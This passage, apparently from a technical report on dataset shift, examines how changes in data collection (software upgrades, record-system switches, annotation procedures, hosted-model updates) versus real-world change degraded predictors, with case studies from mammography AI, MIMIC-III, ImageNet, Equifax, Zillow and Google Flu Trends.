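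The update raised the average first reading from 2.95 to 4.80 metres per second. These are the areas under the curve for three of the models:

| Model | Original software | Updated software |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.902 | 0.941 |
| Boosted decision trees (XGBoost) | 0.872 | 0.934 |
| MARS | 0.894 | 0.847 |

The fourth model, a support vector machine, gave poorly calibrated probabilities, and Cai and colleagues did not compare it across versions. MARS normally stands for multivariate adaptive regression splines, a method that fits a curve using straight segments. The paper almost certainly makes a mistake in expanding it as "motivation, ability, role perceptions, and situational factors", which is a model of workplace behaviour.

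Two of the models probably improved because the new readings contain more information. The manufacturer changed the software to better separate benign from malignant lumps and to display very stiff ones. Cai and colleagues suggest that logistic regression performed well because it is simple, and XGBoost because of its optimisation methods, but they don't explain why MARS got worse.

One possibility, which they did not test, is that the models differ in how they treat readings beyond the range of their training data. In a logistic regression where risk rises with speed, a higher reading always gives a higher predicted risk. A decision tree treats all readings above its highest cut-off alike. In MARS, the last segment continues at the same slope beyond the training data. Suppose a MARS score rises by 2 for each metre per second above 2, up to 6, and then falls by 0.5 for each metre per second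 above 6, because a few stiff lumps in the training data happened to be benign. A reading of 6 scores 8 and a reading of 10 scores 6, so the model ranks the stiffer lump as safer. With the old software, few lumps would have had such high readings.

The evidence that MARS got worse is also weaker than the evidence that the other two models improved. The p-value for MARS was 0.045, which would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three models, while the other two p-values were below 0.001.

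The average reading rose by 63%, so calibration may have worsened even though ranking improved, as in Luijken and colleagues' simulations. Cai and colleagues show calibration plots only for the original software, but they do report net benefit, which weighs the cancers a model finds against its false alarms at a given risk threshold. Logistic regression had a higher net benefit with the update at most thresholds between 19% and 89%, but not below 19%, where doctors often order biopsies.

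Only the comparison between software versions is paired. The women at the test clinic were on average eight years older than those in the training data, and their readings were lower even with the original software (2.95 against 4.02). The models also needed three readings per lump. The clinic had taken only two with each version, so the researchers used the average of the two as the third, which is another small change in data collection.

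### A software upgrade in a breast-screening programme

In the Grampian region of Scotland, researchers ran Mia, an AI system from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on the mammograms of 55,916 women who attended routine screening between 2016 and 2019. With the company's preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of them for further tests, whereas the screening service recalled 5.0%. Nobody had evaluated Mia on this model of mammography machine or on this population before, so the higher recall rate alone does not show that the machine was responsible.

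Kheiron then set a higher threshold for the site, which revealed another problem. On each of four machines, the share of women whom Mia would have recalled jumped in a particular month and stayed high. The image files recorded each machine's software version, and the jumps coincided with an upgrade from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia itself had not changed, but its monthly recall rate rose from between 8.3% and 13.2% on the old software to between 23.8% and 38.6% on the new.

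No woman had a mammogram under both versions to compare them, but there is still strong evidence that the upgrade caused the rise in Mia's recall rate. The four machines switched at different times, so a sudden rise in cancer or a change in who came for screening would have had to follow the same schedule. The monthly recall rate of the first person to read each mammogram ranged from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrades and from 2.5% to 7.9% after them. If the women had changed enough to triple Mia's recall rate, that reader would probably have recalled more of them too.

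Using separate thresholds for the two versions (0.27 and 0.43 on Mia's scale from 0 to 1) lowered the overall recall rate to 13.0%. Mia would then have flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found in the test data, compared with 261 for the first human reader, who recalled 5.4% of women. This fix works like the score alignment that Roschewitz and colleagues tested on a simulated update, but it needed enough confirmed cancers from each version to choose the thresholds.

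*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography AI on 115,973 older mammograms, then ran it at 12 sites on 9,266 current cases without letting it influence care. The distribution shifted, and the threshold needed recalibration. New equipment or a different mix of women could have caused the shift, and without a dated upgrade like Grampian's, we can't tell which from the recalibration alone.

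### A hospital replaces its record system

MIMIC-III is a widely used public database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. In 2008 the hospital replaced its record system, CareVue, with MetaVision, which gave every measurement a new code. The code for heart rate, for example, changed from 211 to 220045.

The public version of MIMIC-III disguises the dates of care, so researchers usually trained and tested models on a random mix of years. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, obtained the true years for 21,877 stays and tested models in chronological order. The models used the first 24 hours of data to predict who would die in intensive care. The researchers retrained the models for each test year, using data from all earlier years.

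They gave the models the same data in several forms. In the raw form, each of 181 codes had its own column. In another, clinical experts grouped the codes into 68 concepts such as heart rate or blood glucose, converted the values to common units and averaged them. The table shows the largest fall in area under the curve between the first test year, 2003, and any later year.

| Model | Raw codes | Clinical concepts |
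|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for time series) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a similar network that models missing values) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Grouping helped because it removed most of the collection change. When the hospital switched, heart rates moved from column 211 to column 220045, which had been empty in all the training data. A model that used raw codes had learned nothing about the new column, and every patient's heart rate appeared not to have been measured. This is the same failure as in Zhou and colleagues' example of the ward and the clinic. Grouping by clinical concept puts both codes in one heart-rate column, so the model still receives heart rates after the switch.

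The patients before and after 2008 were different people, and hospital care also changed over the decade, so a fall in performance over time could have several causes. Comparing raw codes with concepts separates these causes much better, because both versions of a model are tested on the same patients, treatments and outcomes in every year. If changes in the patients had caused the random forest's fall of 0.29, regrouping the columns should not have reduced the fall to 0.06.

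The concepts have some advantage even without a switch. When Nestor and colleagues mixed the years at random, the random forest scored 0.86 with concepts and 0.82 with raw codes. That gap is far too small to explain why the score fell so much more with raw codes after the switch. The remaining fall of 0.06 with concepts could come from changes in patients or care, or from an imperfect match between old and new codes.

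Most models that used raw codes did not recover quickly even when retrained every year with new data, and GRU-D began to recover only after about two years. The full training history still consisted mostly of records with the old codes. Automatic methods were less reliable than the experts' groups. Combining columns by statistical correlation did worse than leaving them alone, while matching the codes' written descriptions to a medical dictionary helped logistic regression and GRU-D but not the random forest or the LSTM.

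The experts had to build the groups by hand, and the groups apply only to this database. Grouping also discards detail. For example, one group combines glucose readings from finger pricks, serum and whole blood, so the model cannot detect when the hospital starts using one kind of test more often.

Nestor and colleagues' results also show how easily an evaluation can hide the effect of a change in data collection. The random forest using raw codes scored 0.82 when years were randomly mixed, but averaged 0.76 when they were kept in chronological order. A random split puts records from both systems into the training data, so the model learns both sets of codes before the test.

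### Repeating the collection of ImageNet

The way cases are chosen can change a predictor's measured performance even when the instruments stay the same. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used throughout the 2010s to compare image classifiers. Its creators searched Flickr and other online sources for photographs, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks, to select the ones that showed a given object.

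Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated this process to make a new test set of 10,000 images. They used Flickr photographs from about the same period and gave workers the same instructions as in the original. Every classifier they tested did worse on the new images, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The most accurate classifier at the time fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

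Chance could explain only about one point of this. The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed on the new images, and each point of improvement on the old test set came with 1.1 points on the new one. This is evidence against another suspected explanation, that years of competition on the same test images had produced classifiers suited to those particular images. If that were the cause, the newest classifiers should have lost most of their advantage on the new images.

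Recht and colleagues then looked at how they had chosen the images. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who selected it is its *selection frequency*. The researchers built three test sets from the same pool of photographs, with different rules:

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies of the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
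| Take images with a frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the images with the highest frequencies | 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers checked all three sets for wrong labels, so the choice of rule alone moved accuracy by about 14 points. That is as much as the range between the convolutional networks they tested, excluding the oldest and a few built to match it. One rule seemed fairest because it matched the frequencies of the original images, which averaged 71% in the same experiment. Its images should have been no harder than the originals, but they gave the largest drop in accuracy.

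Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of that drop to noise in the frequencies. In their analogy, one pile contains coins that always land heads and another contains fair coins. Somebody flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that match the first pile by landing heads every time. About one fair coin in 1,000 will pass. The selected coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but they are still fair, and another ten flips would show it.

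The pool of photographs from Flickr contained many more unclear images than ImageNet, whose creators had already removed them. If eight of ten workers select an image from that pool, there is a greater chance that it was lucky and that its true frequency is lower. Matching on the observed frequency therefore gives a new set with lower true frequencies than the original. In a simple model that Engstrom and colleagues use as an illustration, the new set is a mixture:

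share that follows the original distribution = n / (n + α + β)

Here n is the number of workers per image, and α and β describe the spread of true frequencies in the pool. The rest of the set follows the distribution of the unfiltered pool. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 10/14 or 71% of the new set is as intended. With 40 workers the share rises to 91%, but it never reaches 100%.

To correct this, Engstrom and colleagues measured again, showing both sets of images to 40 new workers each. The average frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the replacements, although the replacements had scored slightly higher in the earlier measurements. Both averages rose, probably because the new experiment accepted only workers with good records, but the workers could not tell which set an image came from.

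Reweighting the new images to match the remeasured frequencies reduced the average accuracy gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Some noise remained even with 40 workers. One statistical correction for it reduced the gap to 4.6 points, and another reduced it to 3.6 ± 1.5. By the second estimate, the selection procedure accounts for about 8 of the 11.7 points. In the original data, using five workers per image instead of ten made the gap larger, as expected under this explanation.

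The rest may come from a real difference between the photographs or from other features of the selection. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the original images had passed two rounds of judgement, years apart, while the replacements had passed only one. If workers' standards had shifted in between, the original images would be clearer because they met both standards. The correction also weakens one argument against overfitting. Before it, a point of improvement on the old images corresponded to clearly more than one point on the new ones, but after it the figure is 1.01 ± 0.09.

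The same bias can arise in any before-and-after study that matches cases on a noisy measurement. Suppose researchers match general-ward patients to intensive-care patients on a single blood-pressure reading. Some of the matched ward patients will have had an unusually low reading that day, so the ward group will be healthier than the intensive-care group. Researchers could detect this with a fresh reading of the matched patients, but not with the original reading, because the groups were matched on it.

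### Emergency admissions during COVID-19

The pandemic was a change in the world, and it could serve as the opposite case to a software upgrade if hospitals had gone on recording patients as before. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* (2021), Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues trained a model on emergency-department visits in Southampton, England, to predict at triage which patients the hospital would admit. They tested it on 37,367 visits that came after the training data but before the national lockdown of March 2020, and on 4,726 visits after the lockdown began.

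The area under the curve fell from 0.856 to 0.826. Fewer people walked in with wounds and other injuries, the average patient was older, and a larger share needed admission. Average precision rose even though the model ranked patients less accurately, because precision rises when the outcome becomes more common. As a made-up example, suppose a model catches 75% of admissions and wrongly flags 20% of other patients. Its precision is 62% if the hospital admits 30% of patients and 79% if it admits half.

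However, the share of patients with recorded vital signs, such as breathing rate and temperature, rose sharply. Some of this rise might have occurred because patients were sicker, since nurses may always have measured sicker patients more often. But the hospital had also started using vital signs to assess the risk of COVID-19, which is a change in the collection process.

The recorded reasons for attendance also changed. The system had no category for COVID-19 at first, so staff put many patients under vague headings such as "unwell adult" and noted signs of a viral infection, like low blood oxygen, in a more detailed field. The hospital later added a COVID-19 category, which the model would have had to treat as a missing value.

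The drop of 0.03 therefore reflects changes in both patients and records, and the study cannot separate their effects. The outcome may also have changed, because admission is the hospital's decision and doctors may have used a different standard during the pandemic.

Duckworth and colleagues propose using Shapley values to monitor how much each input contributes to the model's predictions. Breathing rate became more important in December 2019, perhaps because of influenza, and again when COVID-19 arrived. Such monitoring can point to the right variable, but it cannot show whether patients are breathing faster or nurses are recording their breathing rate more often. Duckworth and colleagues had to use knowledge of the hospital's procedures to interpret the changes.

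A longer study from Western Australia has the same difficulty. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained an admission model on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 455,496 visits between 2018 and 2023. They measured the shift in each input with the *population stability index*:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share), summed over categories

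An index above 0.25 counts as a large shift. The index is 0.72 for the streaming service, where the share recorded as inactive rises from 20% to 60%.

The drift value for presenting complaint, which staff record at triage, exceeded 0.25 in all but one of the 24 quarters, so the drift began well before the pandemic. Age, heart rate and breathing rate hardly drifted, with values of 0.02 or less. If people had started to come for very different reasons, at least one of these would probably have shifted too. This makes a change in how staff chose the categories more plausible, but Williams and colleagues did not investigate it, and some changes in illness would not affect any of the three averages.

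The time since a patient's last emergency visit also drifted. Williams and colleagues attribute this to patients returning more often. Another possible cause is the growing length of the hospital's records. The researchers entered three years when a patient had no earlier visit on file, and fewer patients may have needed that value as the records grew longer.

The original model's average area under the curve was 0.875 over the six years, slightly better than the 0.860 in its training period. But its forecast of the number of beds needed, the sum of all patients' predicted risks, was wrong by an average of 7.4 beds a day. Retraining every six months reduced the error to 4.0 beds. This worked without anyone knowing why the inputs had changed, so the improvement is not evidence for either changed data collection or real-world change as the cause.

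### Updates to hosted models

Many organisations now obtain features or labels from a model that another company hosts, which makes that model part of their data collection process. The provider of Perspective, a service that scores how toxic a piece of text is, retrains it often. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used a later version to rescore the language models in HELM, a public benchmark. The ranking of the models changed, so someone comparing old scores with new ones could mistake a change in the scorer for a difference between models.

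*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that a language model's provider can also change the model's weights, safety rules or servers while customers keep sending requests to the same address. Paired measurement is unusually easy here because the inputs are digital, so a customer can store a set of them and send exactly the same ones again later.

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested models from five providers over 13 months. Each model read a pitch for a start-up and decided whether to invest and how much. Within each experiment, only the founder's name and university varied. Facchini tested four models in September 2025. A year later, their providers had retired two of them and no longer offered another through the route Facchini had used.

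The fourth model was still available under the same identifier, but its pattern of bias differed significantly from the year before. It still offered more money to founders from elite universities, though the premium was about four-fifths of its original size. Because language models can give different answers to the same prompt by chance, Facchini made 248,400 requests in all and tested whether the differences exceeded chance.

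An investment fund that used these amounts as inputs to another predictor would therefore have had different features for the same founders. Facchini measured the hosted models' decisions, not the effect on a later predictor. If the change only scaled every amount down, a simple correction could undo it, but a change in how the model ranks founders would be harder to correct.

*Cross-Version Compatibility of TESSERA Embeddings Through Lightweight Translation* (Yang and Feng, 2026) did measure the effect on a later predictor. TESSERA summarises a year of satellite data for each ten-metre square of land as an embedding, which is a list of 128 numbers. The numbers mean different things in each release, but there are always 128 of them, so a classifier trained on one release accepts another without an error message.

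Yang and Feng trained a classifier to recognise four types of land cover from version 2 embeddings, then ran it on version 1.1 embeddings of the same places in the same year. They also trained a small neural network to convert one version's embeddings into the other's.

| Input to the version 2 classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Version 2 | 93.7% |
| Version 1.1, unconverted | 6.1% |
| Version 1.1, converted | 91.7% |

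Random guessing among four types would give 25% accuracy. The land and the labels are identical in all three rows, so the change of version must have caused the collapse. The successful conversion shows that version 1.1 contained nearly all the information the classifier needed, so the change resembles the earlier example of a switch from kilograms to pounds more than that of a failed join.

The conversion was less reliable elsewhere. At 20 new sites, the classifier reached 77.0% on true version 2 embeddings, 59.7% on the original converter's output, and 78.4% on the output of a converter trained on other places within the new group. Yet the original converter's output was closer to the true embeddings on average, so a team that checked only this similarity would have chosen the worse converter. The new test covers just four sites, and one land type dominates it, so the exact figures may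 not hold elsewhere.

The main tests also feed older embeddings to a classifier trained on newer ones, which is useful where a new release has gaps. After an ordinary update, an older classifier receives new embeddings, and a converter might work better or worse in that direction. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) describes a system that handles this case. Retraining all the models that depend on an old embedding can take months, so the system applies a linear transformation that makes the new embeddings resemble the old ones. In tests that included trials with live users, the models performed as well as before.

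Data can differ even when the version number is the same. Yang and Feng found that some version 2 embeddings they had stored earlier differed from copies they read again later, and they could not determine why. They rebuilt all 6,280 version 2 embeddings in their main dataset from the newer copies before the final comparison.

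## Case reports of deployed predictors that failed

In the before-and-after studies, researchers had access to the data, and some could run the same cases through a predictor twice. When a company's predictor fails, outsiders usually have to rely on the company's own account, a regulator's findings or the claims in a lawsuit. These sources often detail the date and cost of a failure but give much weaker evidence about its cause.

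### Equifax's credit scores

A credit score estimates how likely someone is to repay a debt. Equifax, one of the three nationwide credit bureaus in the United States, keeps files on most American adults and applies scoring models such as FICO's to them. Its software first turns each file into a set of attributes, some of which depend on the current date, such as the time since the person's last late payment.

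On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on its scoring server. The server then calculated some attributes from a fixed date instead of the current one, according to the *Consent Order* (2025) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator. The CFPB describes the faulty code as "test code" that Equifax had put into a live system.

To see how this could lower a score, suppose a model counts late payments over the past 24 months, and the fixed date is six months ago. A payment the person missed 28 months ago is only 22 months old on that date, so it still counts against them. Their accounts also look six months newer than they are. The person's history is the same as before, so this is a collection change.

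The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), a settlement with Equifax, reports that the company began to investigate on 22 March, fixed part of the fault on 6 April and fixed the rest on 8 April. The evidence for the cause is unusually strong because Equifax could recalculate the scores with the correct date and compare the same credit files under two versions of the code.

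In August 2022, Equifax (2022) announced that the scores of fewer than 300,000 people had shifted by 25 points or more. The CFPB, citing the company's analysis, later reported that more than 600,000 people had lost at least 10 points and that 139,000 had lost at least 25. These figures are compatible because a shift can also be a rise and 300,000 was only an upper limit.

Many more people had smaller drops. Equifax estimated that the fault lowered the scores of about 51,000 people seeking credit in Pennsylvania. National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* reports that the company's estimate for New York was about 76,000 people. Scaling up either figure by population suggests that the fault lowered the scores of about 1.3 million people nationwide, roughly half of whom lost fewer than 10 points.

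A fall in score matters most when it crosses a lender's cut-off. If a lender requires 650, a 25-point fall means a refusal for an applicant who started at 665 but not for one who started at 790. Equifax (2022) said its initial analysis indicated that only a small number of people might have received a different credit decision. The CFPB wrote that thousands might have been offered worse terms. Neither estimate measures how much worse the faulty scores were at predicting who would default.

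Equifax corrected the code and sent lenders new scores. Some lenders had used its attributes to calculate their own scores, so it sent them corrected data too. Hudson Valley Press' *AG Letitia James Secures $725,000 From Equifax* reports that dozens of lenders and insurers compensated customers and that Equifax reimbursed them. The company also paid $485,000 to Pennsylvania and $725,000 to New York. The CFPB's $15 million penalty also covered other violations, mainly in how Equifax handled disputes about its files. Equifax neither admitted nor denied the CFPB's findings.

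A second coding error that month duplicated debts in collection in 46,400 files. Equifax corrected the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November, because the error had changed the files themselves. The date fault had left the files intact, so scores were right again as soon as the code was fixed.

### Unity's advertising model

Unity makes software for building video games and also sells advertising inside them. When a game requests an ad, Unity's Audience Pinpointer tool estimates how valuable the player will be to an advertiser, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse. Unity's advertising revenue was strong in January 2022 but slowed sharply in February and March.

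Unity's chief executive, John Riccitiello, gave two causes in the company's *Q1 2022 Prepared Remarks* (2022). A fault in Unity's platform had made Pinpointer less accurate, and the company had lost the value of some of its training data, partly because it had taken in bad data from a large customer. The bad data probably resulted from a change in data collection, although Riccitiello did not say what was wrong with them. The platform fault could have been in the data, the model or the software that served the model's predictions.

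The evidence for both causes is Unity's own account. Riccitiello acknowledged that external factors might have played a part, but he blamed mostly internal ones and called the market otherwise healthy. He may well have been right, since Unity's engineers could inspect the data. But a temporary fault would also reassure investors more than a lasting loss of advertisers, and Unity gave no comparison of the model's accuracy with and without the bad data. Investors sued over what Unity had told them about the tool, and Bloomberg Law's *Unity Software, Major Shareholders Shed Securities Class Action* (2024) reports that a court dismissed the case, at least for the time being. The dismissal does not establish why Pinpointer became less accurate.

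Unity forecast that the two faults would reduce its 2022 revenue by about $110 million, with about 60% of the loss in the second quarter, 30% in the third and 10% in the fourth. Those shares add up to 100%, so the forecast seems to leave out the losses in February and March. Unity did not say how much of the loss came from each fault. The forecast also included the effect of delaying new products while engineers worked on the repair, so it does not isolate the revenue lost to bad predictions.

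The company's revenue forecasts were close. It had expected $290 million to $295 million in the second quarter and reported $297.0 million (Unity, 2022). Unity (2022) also described its third-quarter revenue of $322.9 million as in line with its guidance. These results don't confirm the $110 million figure, because nobody can observe what Unity would have earned without the faults.

Riccitiello expected that, to recover, Unity would have to rebuild its data, then retrain and improve its models, and then wait for customers to spend more. Rejecting the customer's bad data would not have corrected a model already trained on it. The same was true for the streaming service that retrained while its join was broken. Unity also began installing systems to monitor its data and raise alerts.

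### The sepsis alert at the University of Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the medical-records company Epic Systems, scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. The University of Michigan's hospital turned off the alerts in April 2020, after COVID-19 patients began to arrive.

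In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) describe the alerts as spurious and give two explanations. The first is changes in patient demographics, which on their own would be covariate shift. The second is that the pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is concept shift.

The second explanation is easier to connect to false alarms. Suppose 30 of 100 patients with a fever have bacterial sepsis. If another 100 patients arrive with a fever from COVID-19, and five of them have bacterial sepsis, the share of fever patients with bacterial sepsis falls from 30% to 17.5%. A model that relies on fever will then give too many alerts, even though temperature is measured the same way as before.

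The hospital's committee for clinical AI decided to switch off the alerts after nurses complained. One of the letter's authors chairs that committee, so the account is first-hand, but the letter does not give figures for how many alerts were false.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked whether the number of alerts had really risen. They calculated the model's scores at hospitals in four health systems and lined up the data by the week of each system's first COVID-19 case. The figures below are daily averages, counting at most one alert per patient per day.

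| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The share more than doubled partly because hospitals cancelled elective surgery, and those patients tend to be less ill. In the first week the number of patients fell by 1,237 but the number of alerts hardly changed. If the cancellations had been the only cause, there would still have been about 953 alerts a day two weeks later, and the share would have reached 14% instead of 21%. The cancellations don't explain the other 410 alerts a day, which may have come from an influx of sicker patients, for example. Between the second and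 fifth weeks, the number of patients was nearly stable while alerts rose by 44%.

This is good evidence that the alerts had become a greater burden, but not that they had become less accurate, which Wong and colleagues did not test. Many COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill, so a high score may have been correct. COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis, so the number of false alarms also depends on whether the hospital counts only bacterial cases as sepsis. Wong and colleagues point out that treatment routines designed for bacterial sepsis may not suit these patients even when the alert is correct.

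Data collection may have changed too. If American nurses began to record vital signs for more patients, as staff in Southampton did, the model would have had more chances to detect a fever or a fast pulse. The increase in alerts probably came mostly from a real-world change, but nobody has ruled out a contribution from changed data collection.

The model also had problems before the pandemic. *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites an evaluation at a large academic centre in which it had an area under the curve of only 0.63, missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and gave alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Some of the false alarms in April 2020 would have occurred without any shift.

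Neither account measures harm to patients from the excess alerts or their removal. Switching the model off was quick and didn't require the hospital to know the cause, but it also removed any correct alerts.

### Zillow's home-buying losses

Zillow, an American property website, ran a programme called Zillow Offers that bought, renovated and resold homes. In a call quoted by Fortune (2021), its chief executive, Rich Barton, explained that the business depended on forecasting the price of a home three to six months ahead. In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). On 2 November, Zillow announced that it would close the programme.

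In its announcement, Zillow (2021) explained that prices had been far more unpredictable than it had expected. Inman (2021) reports that Barton told investors the error rate had been much more volatile than Zillow had thought possible, and that he mentioned the pandemic, imbalances between supply and demand, and labour shortages. These statements describe large errors in an unusual market, but they don't show how much of the loss came from the market.

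Journalists suggested a more specific cause, that an algorithm trained on past data may not have anticipated a slowdown in sales growth. For homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000, annual growth in the number of sales peaked at 48% in May 2021 and then fell to about 3%, according to Bank of America figures in Fortune (2021). Zillow seemed to have bought most heavily around that peak. This explanation is inferred from timing, and the article describes the cause as unclear. The figures also count sales, whereas Zillow had to predict prices.

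Investors who sued Zillow blame its own decisions. They allege, according to the *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024), that Zillow wanted to buy 5,000 homes a month but was falling behind its competitors, so it started "Project Ketchup" to buy faster. Zillow had previously set its offers with an algorithm and advice from pricing analysts, and the investors say the project introduced systematic "overlays" on those prices. Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed* adds that, according to the suit, the algorithms had at first underestimated how fast prices were rising, so Zillow missed its buying targets and then offered significantly more than its estimates suggested.

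If the investors are right, some of the loss did not come from the predictor at all. The difference between what Zillow paid for a home and what it got back has two parts:

offer − resale price = (forecast − resale price) + (offer − forecast)

The first part on the right is forecast error, and the second is a business decision. Suppose Zillow forecasts a resale price of $400,000 and would normally offer $380,000 to leave room for its costs. If the home sells for $385,000, Zillow has $5,000 left to cover those costs. If an overlay raises the offer to $395,000 and the home sells for exactly $400,000, Zillow is again left with $5,000, although the forecast was perfect. An outsider can't tell the two cases apart from total losses and would need the original forecast for each home.

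Sellers' choices further complicate the comparison, because owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. The homes Zillow bought would therefore tend to be ones it had overvalued, even if its forecasts were correct on average. Buying more homes, or holding them longer because of a shortage of renovation workers, could then increase the losses without any change in the market.

In September 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the decision to let investors sue Zillow as a group (Ninth Circuit, 2025). Zillow had argued that it did not reveal its use of manual overlays until 9 and 17 November 2021, after the period the suit covers. In making that argument, Zillow conceded that it used overlays, but the court did not determine how much they contributed to the losses. By August 2026 Zillow had asked the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling (Real Estate News, 2026).

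Zillow reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million in the third quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. That is about $31,000 for each home it bought that quarter, or 8% of the average price of the homes it sold. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter and planned to cut 25% of its workforce of more than 6,400.

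These losses were also partly forecasts, since they depended on the prices Zillow expected the homes to sell for. In February 2022, Zillow (2022) told shareholders that it was selling the homes faster and on better terms than it had projected, so the final loss may have been smaller than the first announcements suggested. Zillow stopped buying homes rather than repairing the predictor for this use.

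### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008, used the frequency of certain searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Its estimates came out sooner than the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

Google Flu Trends failed in two ways. First, it completely missed the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, which Finlayson and colleagues attribute to too much reliance on the usual seasonal pattern. H1N1 spread outside the normal flu season, so a real-world change exposed a weakness in the model. The second failure was a long run of overestimates. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Early in 2013 they were about twice the official figure.

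Google blamed the overestimates of the 2012–2013 season on heavy news coverage, which could have led healthy people to search for information about flu. That would be a real-world change. Lazer and colleagues thought it could not be the main explanation, because the errors had lasted more than two years and the model had handled earlier scares about bird flu and swine flu.

They considered changes to Google's search service more likely. In June 2011, Google began to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Someone with a cold might follow a suggestion and search for flu. Flu searches would then rise even though no more people were ill, so the shift would come from a change in data collection.

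The dates fit this explanation, but they are weak evidence because Google changes its search service so often. News coverage and search suggestions could also reinforce each other, since a suggestion has more effect on someone who is already worried. A stronger test would compare people who saw the new suggestions with people who did not during the same weeks. Google had the data to do this, but outside researchers had no access to its search logs. They also could not fully check the model, because Google had not published its full list of search terms.

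The harm was measured only as error in the estimates, and nobody has counted the medical decisions they may have affected. Lazer and colleagues recommended combining the search data with the CDC's slightly older figures. This can help whichever explanation is right, because recent official counts show that the estimates are too high even if nobody knows why. Google revised the model but stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

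### Student loans in credit files

The US government paused payments on federal student loans in March 2020, and credit files then listed the loans as up to date, even for many borrowers who had been behind. Payments became due again in October 2023, but the government did not report missed payments to the credit bureaus for another year.

| Period | What borrowers did | What credit files showed |
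|---|---|---|
| March 2020 to September 2023 | Owed no payments | Loans up to date |
| October 2023 to September 2024 | Some paid and some did not | Loans up to date |
| From October 2024 | Some paid and some did not | Missed payments, once they were 90 days late |

In a large sample of credit files, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that the share of student debt at least 90 days late rose from less than 1% at the end of 2024 to nearly 8% in the first quarter of 2025. The timing of this jump comes more from the reporting rules than from a sudden collapse in borrowers' ability to pay. The count of days late started again for everyone in October 2024, so no loan could become 90 days late until around the new year.

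The pause was a change in the real world, because borrowers no longer had to pay. A file that showed a loan as up to date was accurate, but it no longer indicated who would have struggled with the payments. In the year after October 2023, the same entry covered both people who were paying and people who were not. A credit-scoring model could not have told them apart, as with the zeros at the streaming service.

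Some of the late payments in 2025 may still reflect a real deterioration, since borrowers faced higher living costs and many had not made a payment for years. Loan servicers' payment records could show when each person stopped paying. The same borrowers' credit-card and car-loan payments, which banks continued to report, could serve as a negative control. If those payments also worsened suddenly in early 2025, the change in reporting could not be the whole explanation. Steady payments would be weaker evidence that the reporting change was responsible, because people short of money may pay for their car first.

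The jump in recorded delinquency shows that the inputs to credit scores changed, but not how well those scores predicted defaults, so the harm to the predictors is unknown. Resumed reporting corrected new records but could not fill the gap in old ones. A model trained on files from 2020 to 2024 will treat being "up to date" as less informative than it is now, unless its developers mark student-loan status in those years as uninformative.

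### How common each source is

These cases can't show whether changes in data collection or changes in the real world cause more failures. They became public because they were expensive, affected many people or led to lawsuits. Suppose collection changes caused 90 small failures, of which three became public, and real-world changes caused 10, of which five became public. Most of the published cases would then involve real-world changes, although collection changes caused nine times as many failures.

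The bias could also go the other way. A coding error leaves a dated record that a regulator can cite, whereas a model that slowly becomes outdated may never produce an incident to report. Companies also have some choice in how they describe a failure. Unity had an incentive to call its problem temporary, and Zillow to blame an unpredictable market.

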